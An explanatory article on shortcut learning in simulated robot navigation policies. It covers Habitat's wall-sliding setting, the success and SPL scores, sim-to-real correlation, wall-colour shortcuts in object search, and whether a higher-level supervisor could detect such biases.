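# Shortcuts learned by neural navigation policies in simulation, and whether a higher-level policy can detect them

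## How navigation policies are trained in simulation and what a learned shortcut is

A navigation policy is the software that turns a robot's sensor readings and a goal into movements. A learned policy is a neural network, which researchers usually train in a simulator because simulation runs much faster than a real robot and collisions cause no damage. But a simulator copies the world only partially, so a network can score well by relying on a pattern that holds only in simulation, such as a colour that happens to mark the right room. Researchers call such a learned rule a shortcut. Many robots also have a higher-level module that picks intermediate targets for the learned policy or takes over when something goes wrong, but it is far from obvious that this module can detect the policy's shortcuts.

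### A simulated episode and its score

The standard task is point-goal navigation. The agent starts at a random spot in a building it has never visited, without a map, and has to reach a point whose coordinates it knows relative to its start, for example five metres north and three west. *Habitat* (2019), which introduced a simulator of the same name, describes one such episode in full. The agent's body is a cylinder 0.2 metres across and 1.5 metres tall. After every action it receives new observations, which may include a colour image, a depth image (the distance to whatever each pixel shows) and an error-free reading of its own position and heading. It then picks one of four actions: move forward 0.25 metres, turn left by 10 degrees, turn right by 10 degrees, or stop. The agent has 500 actions and succeeds only if it issues the stop action within 0.2 metres of the goal.

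Reinforcement learning turns such episodes into a policy by trial and error. The network acts, the simulator returns a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. In *Habitat*, the reward for each step is the reduction in the agent's distance to the goal, minus a time penalty of 0.01, with a bonus of 10 for reaching the goal. A forward step straight along the best path therefore earns 0.24, and a turn on the spot earns -0.01. The distance is measured along the shortest walkable route, which only a program with the complete floor plan can compute, so it is unavailable to a robot in a real house. The formula has no term for collisions, so an agent that bumps into a table is penalized only for the time it wastes.

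With enough training, a policy can navigate extremely well in simulation. In *DD-PPO*, Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) trained an agent with a depth camera and perfect position sensing for 2.5 billion steps, which they equate to 80 years of human experience. The training took under three days on 64 GPUs. In buildings it had not seen, the agent failed about one episode in a thousand, and its paths came within 3% of the shortest possible.

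The other common method is imitation, where the network learns to copy the choices in recorded runs by a person or a route planner. The network is given the correct answer at every step, so it learns faster, but its errors compound because a small mistake takes the robot somewhere no recording covers, and its next choice is worse. *GN0* (2026) reports this problem with imitation alone and adds a stage of reinforcement learning after it.

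Two scores dominate the field. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal and signals that it has stopped there. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, insisted on the signal, because an agent without it might merely stumble across the goal. They also proposed SPL, success weighted by path length. Each episode gets a score, and SPL is the average of these scores over all episodes:

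$$\text{episode score} = S \times \frac{\ell}{\text{the larger of } p \text{ and } \ell}$$

Here S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest path, and p is the length of the path the agent took. For example, an agent might run four episodes, each with a shortest path of 10 metres, and succeed in three of them with paths of 10, 12.5 and 20 metres. The successes score 1, 0.8 and 0.5 and the failure scores 0, so the success rate is 75% and the SPL is 2.3 / 4, or 0.575.

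Both scores are still standard, though the details vary. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives 3 metres as the typical success radius for robots that follow natural-language instructions, fifteen times the radius in the point-goal task. SPL counts only distance, so, as *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) notes, it does not penalise an agent for turning in place or scraping against furniture on the way to the goal.

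High scores on these measures can fall sharply when the task changes. The winner of the first Habitat competition, in 2019, reached an SPL of 0.948. The organisers then changed the task, and the 2020 winner reached only 0.21, according to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022). A year later the best entry reached 0.74. The drop shows that the 0.948 depended on the conditions of the 2019 task, but it doesn't prove that shortcuts were involved, because the new task was harder. Even an agent with perfect position sensing could score no higher than 0.76 on it.

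### A supervisor above the learned policy

Few simulators accurately reproduce both the look of a building and the physics of a robot, which is one reason to split navigation into two levels. The low-level policy, or local planner, is the learned network that turns sensor readings and a nearby goal into movements. The supervisor above it is any module that chooses its intermediate targets (subgoals), predicts its failures or takes control from it. A supervisor can be a hand-written rule, a route planner or another network. A high-level policy is a supervisor that is a learned policy and issues subgoals or commands.

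In *Long Range Neural Navigation Policies for the Real World* (2019), Wahid, Toshev and colleagues at Google trained a high-level and a low-level policy in different environments. The high-level policy learned from images of one office building, 200 by 100 metres. The team moved a six-camera rig through the building and linked the images into a graph, in which "forward" meant jumping to an image taken roughly a metre ahead and "turn" meant rotating the view by 15 degrees. The network learned by imitation, from shortest paths through the graph, to estimate how much closer each command would bring the robot to its target. The low-level policy learned by reinforcement learning in a synthetic maze of corridors, with a flat laser scan as its only input. Its reward rose with forward speed, fell with turning and dropped to −1 on a collision.

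The high-level policy alone reached its target in 96% of 200 runs on a new scan of the building. The two levels together succeeded in 80% of 40 runs on a physical robot. Wahid and colleagues explain seven of the eight failures. The robot left the area it had trained for in four runs, lost track of its position and spun in one, and hit something while following the low-level policy in two.

Very little information passed upward in this system. The high-level policy received a single bit about obstacles, set to 1 when something was within 0.3 metres. Its training environment had no robot physics, so it had never encountered a failure by the low-level policy. A side experiment suggests that these limits can cause navigation to fail. When the team replaced the learned low-level policy with a standard hand-built local planner, successes fell from nine runs in ten to six. Typically, the high-level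 policy had sent the robot into places where the planner would not execute a forward command in any of 24 directions. Ten runs is a tiny sample, but the reason for the failures seems fairly clear.

Systems with much larger models still use this split. In *Ground Slow, Move Fast* (2025), a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, marks a pixel in the camera image as the next waypoint, and a faster network generates the path to it.

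### Where shortcuts come from

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. It illustrates this with an anecdote, heard in conversation, about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtle shades of colour. Rats barely see colour, and these were smelling the paint. As long as every test maze has the same paint, seeing and smelling give the same score, so only a test in which the two rules give different answers can separate them.

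Some shortcuts in navigation policies come from flawed physics or scoring in the simulator, and these are called simulator exploits. For example, an agent in Habitat can slide along a wall it has walked into. Scoring flaws can be subtler. In *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged Sensor Guided Contrastive Learning* (2026), a policy trained in simulation drove a small wheeled robot with 60% success indoors and 40% outdoors, over only ten trials. Near the goal, the robot sometimes backed up. The researchers attribute this to their reward, which penalised reversing and turning equally, so correcting a position by reversing could incur a smaller penalty.

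Accidental visual regularities are another source of shortcuts. In *Habitat*, an agent with only a depth camera succeeded in 89% of episodes in new buildings from one collection, while an agent with depth and colour succeeded in 80%. The paper attributes the difference to overfitting, because houses differ so much in appearance that colour gives the network more details specific to the training houses to overfit. Whether a regularity is spurious depends on where the robot will work. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that their near-perfect agent exploits the statistics of floor plans in apartments and offices, which would help it in another apartment but perhaps hurt it in a ship.

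Policies can also learn shortcuts from recorded demonstrations. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm on two batches of recordings, each with its own camera viewpoint and its own instruction. When they gave the second instruction from the first viewpoint, the arm carried out the first task. They define a policy as having learned a shortcut if its actions depend on irrelevant factors (viewpoint, background) even when the relevant ones (instruction, object position) are held fixed. A policy can learn a shortcut whenever the two kinds of factor are correlated in the training data.

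They measure that dependence on a scale from 0 to 1. For two equally large batches with nothing in common, it equals 4 / (C + 4), where C is the total variety within the batches, in bits, summed over both kinds of factor. With one viewpoint and one task per batch, C is 0 and the dependence is 1, because the viewpoint determines the task. With eight equally common viewpoints and eight equally common tasks per batch, C is 12 and the dependence falls to 0.25. This drop slightly overstates the improvement, because the viewpoint still provides one bit of information about which batch a scene comes from, and only that bit's share of the total has shrunk. Removing the cue requires overlapping batches, with the same tasks appearing from both sets of viewpoints.

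A bookshelf experiment in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) measured how much a shortcut can harm performance. A robot had to pull out a book horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top, but in the demonstrations each motion mostly appeared with its own background colour. The policy succeeded only 44% of the time against the colour associated with horizontal pulling, and it often toppled the upper book. Its success rate rose to 84% after the researchers traced the failures to particular demonstrations and rebalanced the data. That repair required the training recordings, which a supervisor on a working robot would not normally have. Both experiments used robot arms, but policies trained on recorded driving can have a similar problem called causal confusion, in which they mistake a by-product of the driver's behaviour for its cause.

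### A worked example with coloured doors

Suppose a robot reaches two doors, one of which leads to an open corridor. In the training buildings, that door is green in 98% of episodes. A noisy depth sensor also indicates which door leads to the corridor, but it is right only 95% of the time. A policy that chooses by colour succeeds in 98% of episodes and one that chooses by depth succeeds in 95%, so training to maximise reward favours using colour.

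Using both cues does not help. If their errors are independent, colour is right and depth wrong in 0.98 × 0.05 = 4.9% of episodes, and the reverse holds in 0.02 × 0.95 = 1.9%. Colour is therefore the better bet whenever the cues disagree, so the best possible policy ignores depth. In a building where paint colour is unrelated to the corridors, the colour policy succeeds only 50% of the time. The depth policy, which training did not select, would still succeed 95% of the time.

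The network learned the best rule for the simulation it was trained in, so the training run did not malfunction. Real networks may rely on the paint even when it is a less reliable cue than in this example. According to *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025), shortcut learning arises when the misleading cue is easier to learn, even if the proper cue predicts the right action better.

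The usual countermeasure is domain randomisation, in which the simulator randomly varies colours, textures, lighting, friction or robot mass during training so that no particular value stays tied to the right action. If the simulator randomly repainted the doors for every episode, colour would be right only half the time in training as well, and the policy would learn to use depth instead. Geirhos and colleagues judge that such variation helps a lot in closing the gap between simulation and reality. *QuadVerse* (2026) trained the navigation policy of a four-legged robot wholly in simulation and randomised the robot's mass, its friction and the outside forces acting on it. But door colour would be randomised only if someone thought to include it, and randomisation does not remove a flaw that is the same in every version of the simulator. *NavRL++* (2026) still describes the transfer from simulation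 to reality as unresolved.

### What a score leaves out

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained "blind" point-goal agents that sensed only their own motion. In buildings new to them, these agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes, compared with 94.0% for an earlier agent with a depth camera. The success rates alone don't show which agent can see. The blind agents had a lower SPL (62.9% against 83.0%), but this only means that their paths were longer.

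Finding out what the blind agents relied on required studying both their behaviour and their network. The agents follow walls. They have no collision sensor, yet a simple classifier applied to their internal memory could tell collisions from free movement with 98% accuracy. When their memory was limited to a single step, their success rate fell to nearly zero. Another agent, trained in one building with fixed coordinates, memorised the shortest paths instead, and it always succeeded in that building but failed everywhere else.

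Wall-following carried over to new buildings, so it is not a shortcut in the strict sense. However, Wijmans and colleagues tested it only with noise-free motion, and a real robot's wheels slip. The result also suggests that a policy with a camera and a 95% success rate might not be using the camera.

### Four things "detecting a bias" can mean

If the score is not enough, a supervisor needs other evidence, and how much it needs depends on its job. To predict, before the robot sets off, that it will probably go wrong at the fork, the supervisor may need only a record of past failures at similar forks, without knowing why they happened. Noticing a failure as it happens takes even less evidence, such as the robot standing in front of a closed door for a minute without getting any nearer its goal.

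Identifying the cause is much harder, because the supervisor has to establish that the policy follows the paint. It would have to see both colour and depth and find cases where they conflict. The two cues disagree in 6.8% of episodes in the training buildings and 50% in the repainted building, but a supervisor that receives only a report of success or failure can't tell how often they disagree. Choosing another route requires an alternative and some estimate that it is safer. A planner can avoid the fork without knowing anything about doors, but may have no other route even if it correctly identifies the paint as the cause.

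A supervisor trained in the same simulator as the policy it oversees encounters the same green doors, and the policy's choices look nearly perfect in that simulator. What information would the supervisor need to detect a bias that isn't apparent there?

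## Sliding along walls in the Habitat simulator

By default, when an agent in Habitat walks into a wall, the simulator slides it along the wall. A policy can therefore learn to get around by scraping along obstacles with almost no penalty in simulation, whereas a robot with bump sensors stops on contact.

### How a slide works

Habitat represents the floor as a navigation mesh, which covers every spot where the agent's body fits. When the agent moves forward, the simulator checks the point 0.25 metres ahead. If that point is off the mesh and sliding is on, the simulator projects it back onto the mesh, and the agent ends up further along the wall. If sliding is off, the simulator rejects the move and the agent stays roughly where it was. Sliding doesn't affect turning. AI Habitat's *SimulatorConfiguration* documentation lists sliding as a true-or-false setting, "allow_sliding".

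The distance an agent loses by sliding depends on its angle to the wall. An agent that faces a straight wall at 30 degrees keeps 0.25 × cos 30°, or about 0.22 metres, of each step, so it needs five forward actions to cover one metre of wall. Turning parallel to the wall first would take seven actions, three turns of 10 degrees and four forward. Since the reward penalises extra actions but not collisions, the agent earns slightly more over this short stretch by sliding than by turning first. Sliding also reduces its need to see exactly where the wall is.

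Sliding also distorts SPL, because Habitat measures path length by adding up the straight-line distances between the agent's positions before and after each action. This is accurate along a flat wall, but when an agent slides around a protruding corner, the straight line cuts through the obstacle and is shorter than the path the agent took. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) found that agents exploited this to take paths that were "better than optimal", or shorter than any walkable route. SPL caps each episode at 1, so such a path can't score higher than an optimal one, but the undercounted distance can offset a detour. For example, an agent that walks 10.3 metres on a 10-metre route scores 1 instead of 0.97 if sliding removes 0.3 metres from the count.

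*ObjectNav Revisited* lists four simulators besides Habitat that let agents slide along walls by default, including DeepMind Lab and AI2-THOR. It traces the behaviour to game engines, where sliding makes control smoother for human players.

### Nine policies in a real room and its copy

Kadian and colleagues tested whether a policy that beats another in simulation also beats it on a robot. They scanned a 6.5 by 10 metre laboratory room in three layouts, with cardboard boxes as obstacles, and loaded the scans into Habitat. They ran nine point-goal policies on the same five routes in each layout, three times per route, both in the simulator and on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. Of the 810 runs, the 405 on the robot took 40.5 hours. The robot located itself with a laser scanner to within about 7 centimetres, and the success radius was 20 centimetres, so position errors probably didn't decide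 many results.

To summarise the comparison, the team introduced the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient, or SRCC. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation, taken across policies. If policy *i* scores $s_i$ in simulation and $r_i$ on the robot, and bars mark the averages over all policies, then

$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(r_i - \bar{r})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_i (r_i - \bar{r})^2}}$$

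An SRCC of 1 means that the nine points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The SRCC can be 1 even when the simulated scores are wrong, for example if the simulator overstates every policy's success rate by 30 percentage points.

Under the 2019 Habitat competition settings, which allowed sliding and made movement perfectly accurate, the SRCC was 0.18 for success and 0.603 for SPL. Nine of the 36 pairs of policies switched order by SPL between simulation and the robot. The SRCC for success was low because eight of the nine policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, so their simulated success rates barely distinguished them, while their success rates on the robot varied widely.

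The team then tested the same policies in simulation with sliding on and off, at eleven levels of simulated movement error. The best combination was no sliding and no movement error, which raised the SRCC to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL and cut the swapped pairs to five.

These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the team chose the settings using the same nine policies and the same room on which it measured the gains. Nine policies is also a small sample for a correlation, and the usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.41 to 0.97 around 0.844. A fix for one task may not carry over to another, since SRCC has also been low in object search.

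The competition's organisers switched sliding off in 2020. According to AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2020*, they also added movement errors and camera noise that year, so the removal of sliding explains at most part of the drop in the winning score.

### Robot scores after training with sliding

Kadian and colleagues' results are less dramatic than their statement that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world". The table shows the average SPL of all nine policies on the robot and in the simulated copy of the room. A movement error of 1.0 is the full amount measured on a real LoCoBot.

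| Camera input | Sliding in training | Movement error in training | SPL on the robot | SPL in the copy, sliding on | SPL in the copy, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | off | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Depth | off | 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Depth | on | 0 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Depth estimated from colour | off | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Depth estimated from colour | off | 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
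| Depth estimated from colour | on | 0 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Colour | off | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Colour | off | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Colour | on | 0 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Among the agents with colour input, the one trained with sliding did best on the robot by a wide margin. With each of the other two inputs, the agent trained with sliding came in the middle. We can't tell from these results whether training with sliding makes an agent worse on the robot, because every agent trained with sliding had no movement error in training and every other agent had some. Movement error clearly mattered. Among the agents trained without sliding, those with the full amount scored 0.11 to 0.15 higher on the robot than those with half. Testing with sliding, however, did make the simulator less accurate at predicting performance on the robot. The colour agent trained with sliding scored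 0.80 in the simulated copy of the room with sliding on, 0.64 with it off, and 0.61 in the real room.

The team also tested the agents in a larger set of scanned, furnished homes and offices. The three agents that had trained with sliding lost 0.24 to 0.31 of SPL when the team turned sliding off. The other six lost 0.09 to 0.25, although they had no chance to learn to slide during training. Some of the inflated score therefore comes from sliding making the task easier, rather than from a learned exploit.

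A hand-written rule gives a rough idea of how much easier sliding makes navigation. The rule heads straight for the goal and, whenever it touches an obstacle, follows the edge in the shorter direction without ever getting stuck. With access to the floor plan, it reached an SPL of 0.46 in the scanned buildings, compared with 0.59 for a learned agent with a depth camera and no sliding. Sliding lets any agent roughly follow this rule just by moving forward. That wouldn't be enough on its own, though, because the rule's SPL was only 0.05 on routes longer than 10 metres, compared with 0.23 for the learned agent.

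### A setting that stayed on

Sliding remained Habitat's default after 2020, so research teams have to turn it off themselves. Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) found in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* that one influential method had sliding enabled. In image-goal navigation, the agent receives a photograph taken at the goal and must compare it with its current view to work out how to get there. Researchers disagreed about whether a network could learn this comparison from the navigation reward alone.

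FGPrompt seemed to show that a small network trained only by reinforcement learning could nearly match a much larger agent. It stacks the two images into one input, and its reported success rate was 92%. The larger agent, DEBiT, had reached 94%, but its image-comparison network was first trained separately to estimate the relative position of two views. Monaci and colleagues checked the public code of six navigation methods and found that all but FGPrompt turned sliding off. FGPrompt's code included a file with sliding set to off, but nothing appeared to use it. The researchers then ran the program and confirmed that the agent could slide in both training and testing.

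They retrained both kinds of agent under identical conditions. All figures are success rates in buildings that the agents had not trained in.

| Agent | Trained and tested with sliding | Trained and tested without | Trained with, tested without | Trained with, then further trained and tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small agent (FGPrompt's design) | 83.6% | 31.7% | 54.6% | 65.7% |
| DEBiT, pre-trained | 90.5% | 81.7% | 59.5% | 79.6% |

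The small agent's success falls by more than half without sliding, while DEBiT loses about nine points. Monaci and colleagues conclude that training by reinforcement alone does much worse than pre-training under realistic conditions. (Their summary of this result labels the realistic condition "Sliding=True", but this must be a slip, since their tables and the rest of their text require "False".)

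With sliding turned off, the small agent that had trained with sliding scored 23 points higher than the one that had trained without it, and 34 points higher after another 100 million steps of training without sliding. If sliding had taught it only a shortcut, it should have done worse, so it must have learned something useful that the other agent missed.

Part of what the agent learned from training with sliding was perception. The researchers froze each agent's image network and trained a small add-on to read from it where the goal photograph had been taken. The add-on was correct to within 2 metres and 20 degrees in 41.6% of cases for the agent trained with sliding, and in 31.9% for the agent trained without it. They also moved only the sliding-trained image network into a new agent and trained the rest from scratch without sliding. This agent reached 38.5%, which is better than 31.7%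 but far below 65.7%. Moving only the memory and decision parts gave 6.1%, so these were of little use without the image network they had been trained with.

Monaci and colleagues suspect that an agent trained without sliding gets stuck so often that it rarely reaches the last few metres before the goal, and so gets little practice at comparing its view with the photograph. Sliding would help an unskilled agent reach the goal and learn to recognise when it has arrived. They present this explanation as a conjecture, but they did confirm that the policy kept getting stuck.

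The results for DEBiT fit this explanation. Its image-comparison network was pretrained and frozen, so sliding could not improve it. Training with sliding only hurt DEBiT's performance when sliding was turned off, with 59.5% success compared with 81.7% for the agent trained without it. Further training raised the 59.5% to 79.6%, still slightly lower than the agent that had never slid. In both designs, agents trained with sliding lost about 30 points when it was turned off. The small agent trained with sliding compared well only because the small agent trained without it was much weaker.

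This complicates the idea that a shortcut is something to remove. The same setting gave the small agent both a bad habit and better visual perception. A supervisor that rejected every policy with a history of sliding would have picked the 31.7% agent over the 65.7% one.

### Time-outs and early stops

The agents also failed in different ways. Monaci and colleagues sorted 994 test episodes without sliding into successes, time-outs and early stops. In a time-out the agent uses up its 1,000 actions, and in an early stop it signals arrival more than a metre from the goal.

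The small agent trained with sliding failed mainly by getting stuck and timing out, mostly far from the goal. DEBiT trained with sliding showed a similar pattern. The small agent trained without sliding stopped too early in most of its episodes.

An observer who knew that each agent came from one of these training runs could guess which one from the pattern in a handful of failures. Without that knowledge, the observer would have to consider other explanations. A robot that times out against a wall may have learned to slide, may have a camera that misses glass, or may never have practised backing out of a corner. Even Monaci and colleagues say only that sliding is the likely reason.

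Early stops are even harder to interpret. In the small agent, they seem to come from poor perception, which came from getting stuck during training, so nothing in the agent's behaviour at the end of an episode points to a wall. But an agent can also stop early because it is currently stuck. OmniNav, which follows written instructions, gives up after 25 decisions without progress, so a wall that would cause a time-out in another system causes an early stop in OmniNav.

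With a record of commands and positions, the supervisor could tell that an obstacle had blocked the agent if repeated forward commands did not change its position. To show that the policy depends on sliding, one would have to run it on the same episodes with sliding on and off. Distinguishing an agent that learned to use walls from one that never learned to avoid them would probably require retraining it, as Monaci and colleagues did. Neither test is possible on a robot in a real house, because sliding cannot be switched on or off there.

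Engineers have often built ways to free stuck agents without diagnosing why they get stuck. RxR-CE, a set of instruction-following tasks in Habitat, forbids sliding, and *Bridging the Gap Between Learning in Discrete and Continuous Environments* (2022) reports that agents there easily become trapped. It adds a function that tries steps around a stuck agent to find a way out. In *1st Place Solutions for RxR-Habitat Vision-and-Language Navigation Competition (CVPR 2022)* (2022), the agent compared each camera frame with the previous one and, if little had changed, tried a forward step in several preset directions. *ETPNav* (2023) used the same routine, called Tryout, and beat a learned point-goal controller on RxR-CE by about three percentage points in success rate at every robot width tested.

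### Which signals reveal a slide

The most detailed follow-up, *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, October 2026), tested six published instruction-following agents on the same 1,839 episodes with sliding on and off, without retraining them. Turning sliding off lowered success rates by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. OmniNav had the highest success rate with sliding, 67.5%, and fell to 31.4% without it. Of the papers Pham et al. surveyed that report standard results on such tasks, only three state which sliding setting they used.

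With sliding on, between 38.5% and 56.8% of each agent's successful episodes included at least one collision. The first contact typically came a third to almost half of the way through the episode, so these were not just bumps at the destination. When Pham and colleagues turned sliding off, 44% to 91% of the successes with a collision became failures, compared with 11% to 42% of those without one. The share of episodes in which an agent got stuck rose from around 5% to between 43% and 71%. Some of this reflects the test set-up, because the team had disabled ETPNav's Tryout routine.

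They then asked which information could warn of a collision within the next three actions, with sliding off. They scored each signal by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen risky moment above a randomly chosen safe one, where 0.5 is guessing. They compared three sources:

- The policy's own outputs, such as how evenly it spread its preferences over the available actions, scored between 0.30 and 0.67. Values below 0.5 can still carry information, but the direction varied from agent to agent.
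- Depth measurements of the space ahead scored between 0.76 and 0.83.
- Movement history scored between 0.86 and 0.98. This signal only records whether the agent has returned to a position and heading from which an earlier forward step failed.

When movement history predicts a collision, it is almost always right, because a wall that blocked the agent once will block it again. For one agent, all 28,428 forward steps flagged this way ended in a collision. But movement history can't predict the first contact at a new spot, which requires depth information. The policy's outputs were a poor guide to either kind of collision, so a supervisor that checks only the policy's confidence would miss most of them. Pham and colleagues note that the network's internal activity might still predict collisions, but they did not test this.

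Movement history is much less useful for detecting collisions when sliding is on, because the agent keeps moving after it hits a wall. Some programs detect collisions by checking whether a forward action produced almost no movement. Pham and colleagues found that, with sliding on, this check missed every collision in 78% to 88% of the episodes that contained one. For one agent, the check found contact in 6.4% of successful episodes, when the true figure was 41.7%.

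In simulation, a supervisor could apply a stricter check using only the commands and exact positions: it could flag any movement shorter than commanded. Habitat sets its collision flag by the same rule, so it detects the agent that covers 0.22 metres instead of 0.25. On a physical robot, wheel slip could easily hide a shortfall of three centimetres, although a real wall would usually produce a much larger one.

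New simulators can still have this problem. *Image2Sim* (2026) includes sliding on purpose and describes it as physically plausible. It counts an agent as stuck if it moves less than 0.1 metres and turns less than 15 degrees over four steps. If its slides follow the same geometry as Habitat's, an agent taking four forward steps against a flat wall would count as stuck only if it faced the wall within about 6 degrees of head-on. At any larger angle, it would slide far enough to be logged as making progress.

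Pham and colleagues also built a simple supervisor from the two useful signals. It blocks a forward step if the depth image shows too little room or if the same step has failed before, then turns the agent towards the nearest clear heading and returns control to the policy. It needs no training or access to the policy's internals, but it does need depth images from all around the agent, and nobody has tried it on a physical robot. With sliding off, it raised the success rates of five agents by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points, recovering 49% to 81% of what each had lost. In a test on one agent, the memory of failed steps alone produced the whole gain in success, from 50.5% to 57.6%. The increase in collision-free episodes came from the depth check.

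With sliding on, the same supervisor removed 58% to 88% of collision steps, but success changed by less than one point. A supervisor trained in the sliding simulator with success as its only reward would therefore have had almost no incentive to learn this behaviour. It would need a penalty for contact or some training with walls that stop the robot.

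## Wall colours as a cue for finding objects

A simulator's decoration can mislead an agent, as its physics can. In *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024) measured how much harm this can do by giving each type of room its own wall colour in training, then changing the colours for the test.

### Red kitchens, green bedrooms, blue living rooms

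In object-goal navigation, the agent receives the name of an object, such as "bed", instead of coordinates. It has to find one in an unfamiliar house and signal that it has done so while the object is in view and within a metre. The agent in this experiment had a colour camera but no depth sensor, and could take up to 500 actions per episode.

The houses came from ProcTHOR-10k, a collection of 10,000 editable, computer-generated homes. The team picked homes with a kitchen, a bedroom and a living room, and chose three target objects for each room (for example, the fridge, kettle and apple for the kitchen). They removed almost every difference between the houses apart from layout. Each house had exactly one of each target, always in the expected room. All fridges looked alike, as did all beds, and there were no windows or wall decorations. In the 20 training houses, kitchens had red walls,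 bedrooms had green and living rooms had blue.

The agent was EmbCLIP, then one of the strongest designs for this task. It processes what the camera sees with the image encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to produce similar lists of numbers, called embeddings, for a picture and its written description. The image encoder stayed frozen, and reinforcement learning trained only the network after it, which has a memory and picks the actions. The reward was much like Habitat's.

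The team tested the agent in five new layouts, with 1,080 episodes per condition. With the training colours, it succeeded in 68% of episodes and had an SPL of 0.39. Repainting only the target's room in one of the other two colours reduced success to 30% and SPL to 0.13. On average, repainting more rooms lowered success further.

### Was the agent looking for the colour?

The agent had seen all three colours in training, so an unfamiliar colour can't explain the drop. But it had never seen a green kitchen, and may not have recognised the room as a kitchen.

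To rule this out, Hoftijzer and colleagues compared two ways of repainting the other rooms. Suppose the target is a fridge and its kitchen is now green. A "nondeceptive" change leaves no red walls anywhere in the house, while a "deceptive" one makes the bedroom or living room red. The kitchen looks equally odd in both cases, so an agent that merely struggles with odd kitchens should do about equally badly. An agent that looks for red should do worse when there is a red bedroom to walk into. The deceptive changes did hurt more, even compared with nondeceptive changes to several rooms. (They also become more common as the number of repainted rooms grows, from half of the possible colour arrangements with two rooms to three-quarters with three, which probably explains part of the further decline.)

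The failed episodes were also much shorter after deceptive changes than after nondeceptive ones, where the agent searched large parts of the house. The team conjectures that after a deceptive change the agent goes straight to the room with the learned colour, fails to find the target there and ends the episode. In one example, an agent sent to find a bed entered a green living room and stopped when it saw the sofa, without ever searching the bedroom.

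This failure is hard to spot from movement alone, because the agent navigates competently to the wrong place. The history of blocked steps, which predicted collisions well in the sliding experiments, would look normal. A supervisor with its own object detector could detect that no bed is in view and reject the stop. But it couldn't tell that wall colour caused the mistake, because colour always matches room type in the training houses.

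In *Language-Based Augmentation to Mitigate Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, an extended version of the paper, Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024) looked for the source of the shortcut in the image encoder. They trained a small classifier to name the room from CLIP's embeddings, using 200 camera frames per room in the training colours, and tested it on the six pairings of room and colour it had not seen. On frames that included furniture, it was right 16.8% of the time, about half the rate expected from random guessing, and it labelled 94.2% of the green kitchens as bedrooms. On frames with only walls, floor and ceiling, its answer matched the wall colour every time, so it scored 0%.

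This classifier's errors show that wall colour is easier to read from these embeddings than room type, which makes the shortcut easy to learn. They don't prove that the agent uses wall colour in the same way, because the classifier is separate from the agent's decision network.

### Changing the colours with words

The obvious remedy is domain randomisation, but it requires a simulator in which someone can repaint the walls. That is difficult when the houses are scans of real homes. The team's alternative, language-based augmentation, leaves the images alone and changes their embeddings:

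1. A person writes a phrase for each variation of the suspicious feature. Here the phrases were "red wall", "green wall" and "blue wall", each inserted into "a photo of a ...".
2. CLIP's text encoder turns each phrase into an embedding.
3. The program subtracts every phrase's embedding from every other's. Three phrases give six differences, such as "blue wall" minus "green wall".
4. At each time step, the program picks one difference at random, multiplies it by a fixed strength and adds it to the embedding of the current camera image. The result goes to the network that chooses the action.

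If I is the image embedding, T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the phrase embeddings and α is the strength, then the network receives

$$I' = I + \alpha\,(T_i - T_j), \qquad i \neq j$$

The method relies on CLIP embedding images and text in the same space. If the camera shows a bedroom with green walls, adding the embedding of "blue wall" to the image's embedding and subtracting that of "green wall" should give roughly the embedding of a bedroom with blue walls, although the simulator has never rendered one.

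The program doesn't check which colour is in view, so only two of the six differences subtract green from a green bedroom. The other four either add more green or swap two colours that aren't there. The method probably works anyway because all six differences between the three phrases lie in one plane of the embedding space. Random shifts within that plane scramble the information about wall colour and leave most of the rest intact, so the network has to learn to use other cues, such as furniture.

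The method adds one layer to the agent and raised training time only from 88 to 90 GPU-hours. It needs CLIP's complete image embedding, so the team tested it on EmbCLIP's "open-world" variant. This variant uses that embedding directly but performs worse than the "closed-world" variant in the first experiment.

| Agent | Success, training colours | Success, target's room repainted | SPL, training colours | SPL, target's room repainted |
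|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmbCLIP, closed-world | 68% | 30% | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| EmbCLIP, open-world | 45% | 14% | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| EmbCLIP, open-world, with augmentation | 39% | 30% | 0.17 | 0.12 |

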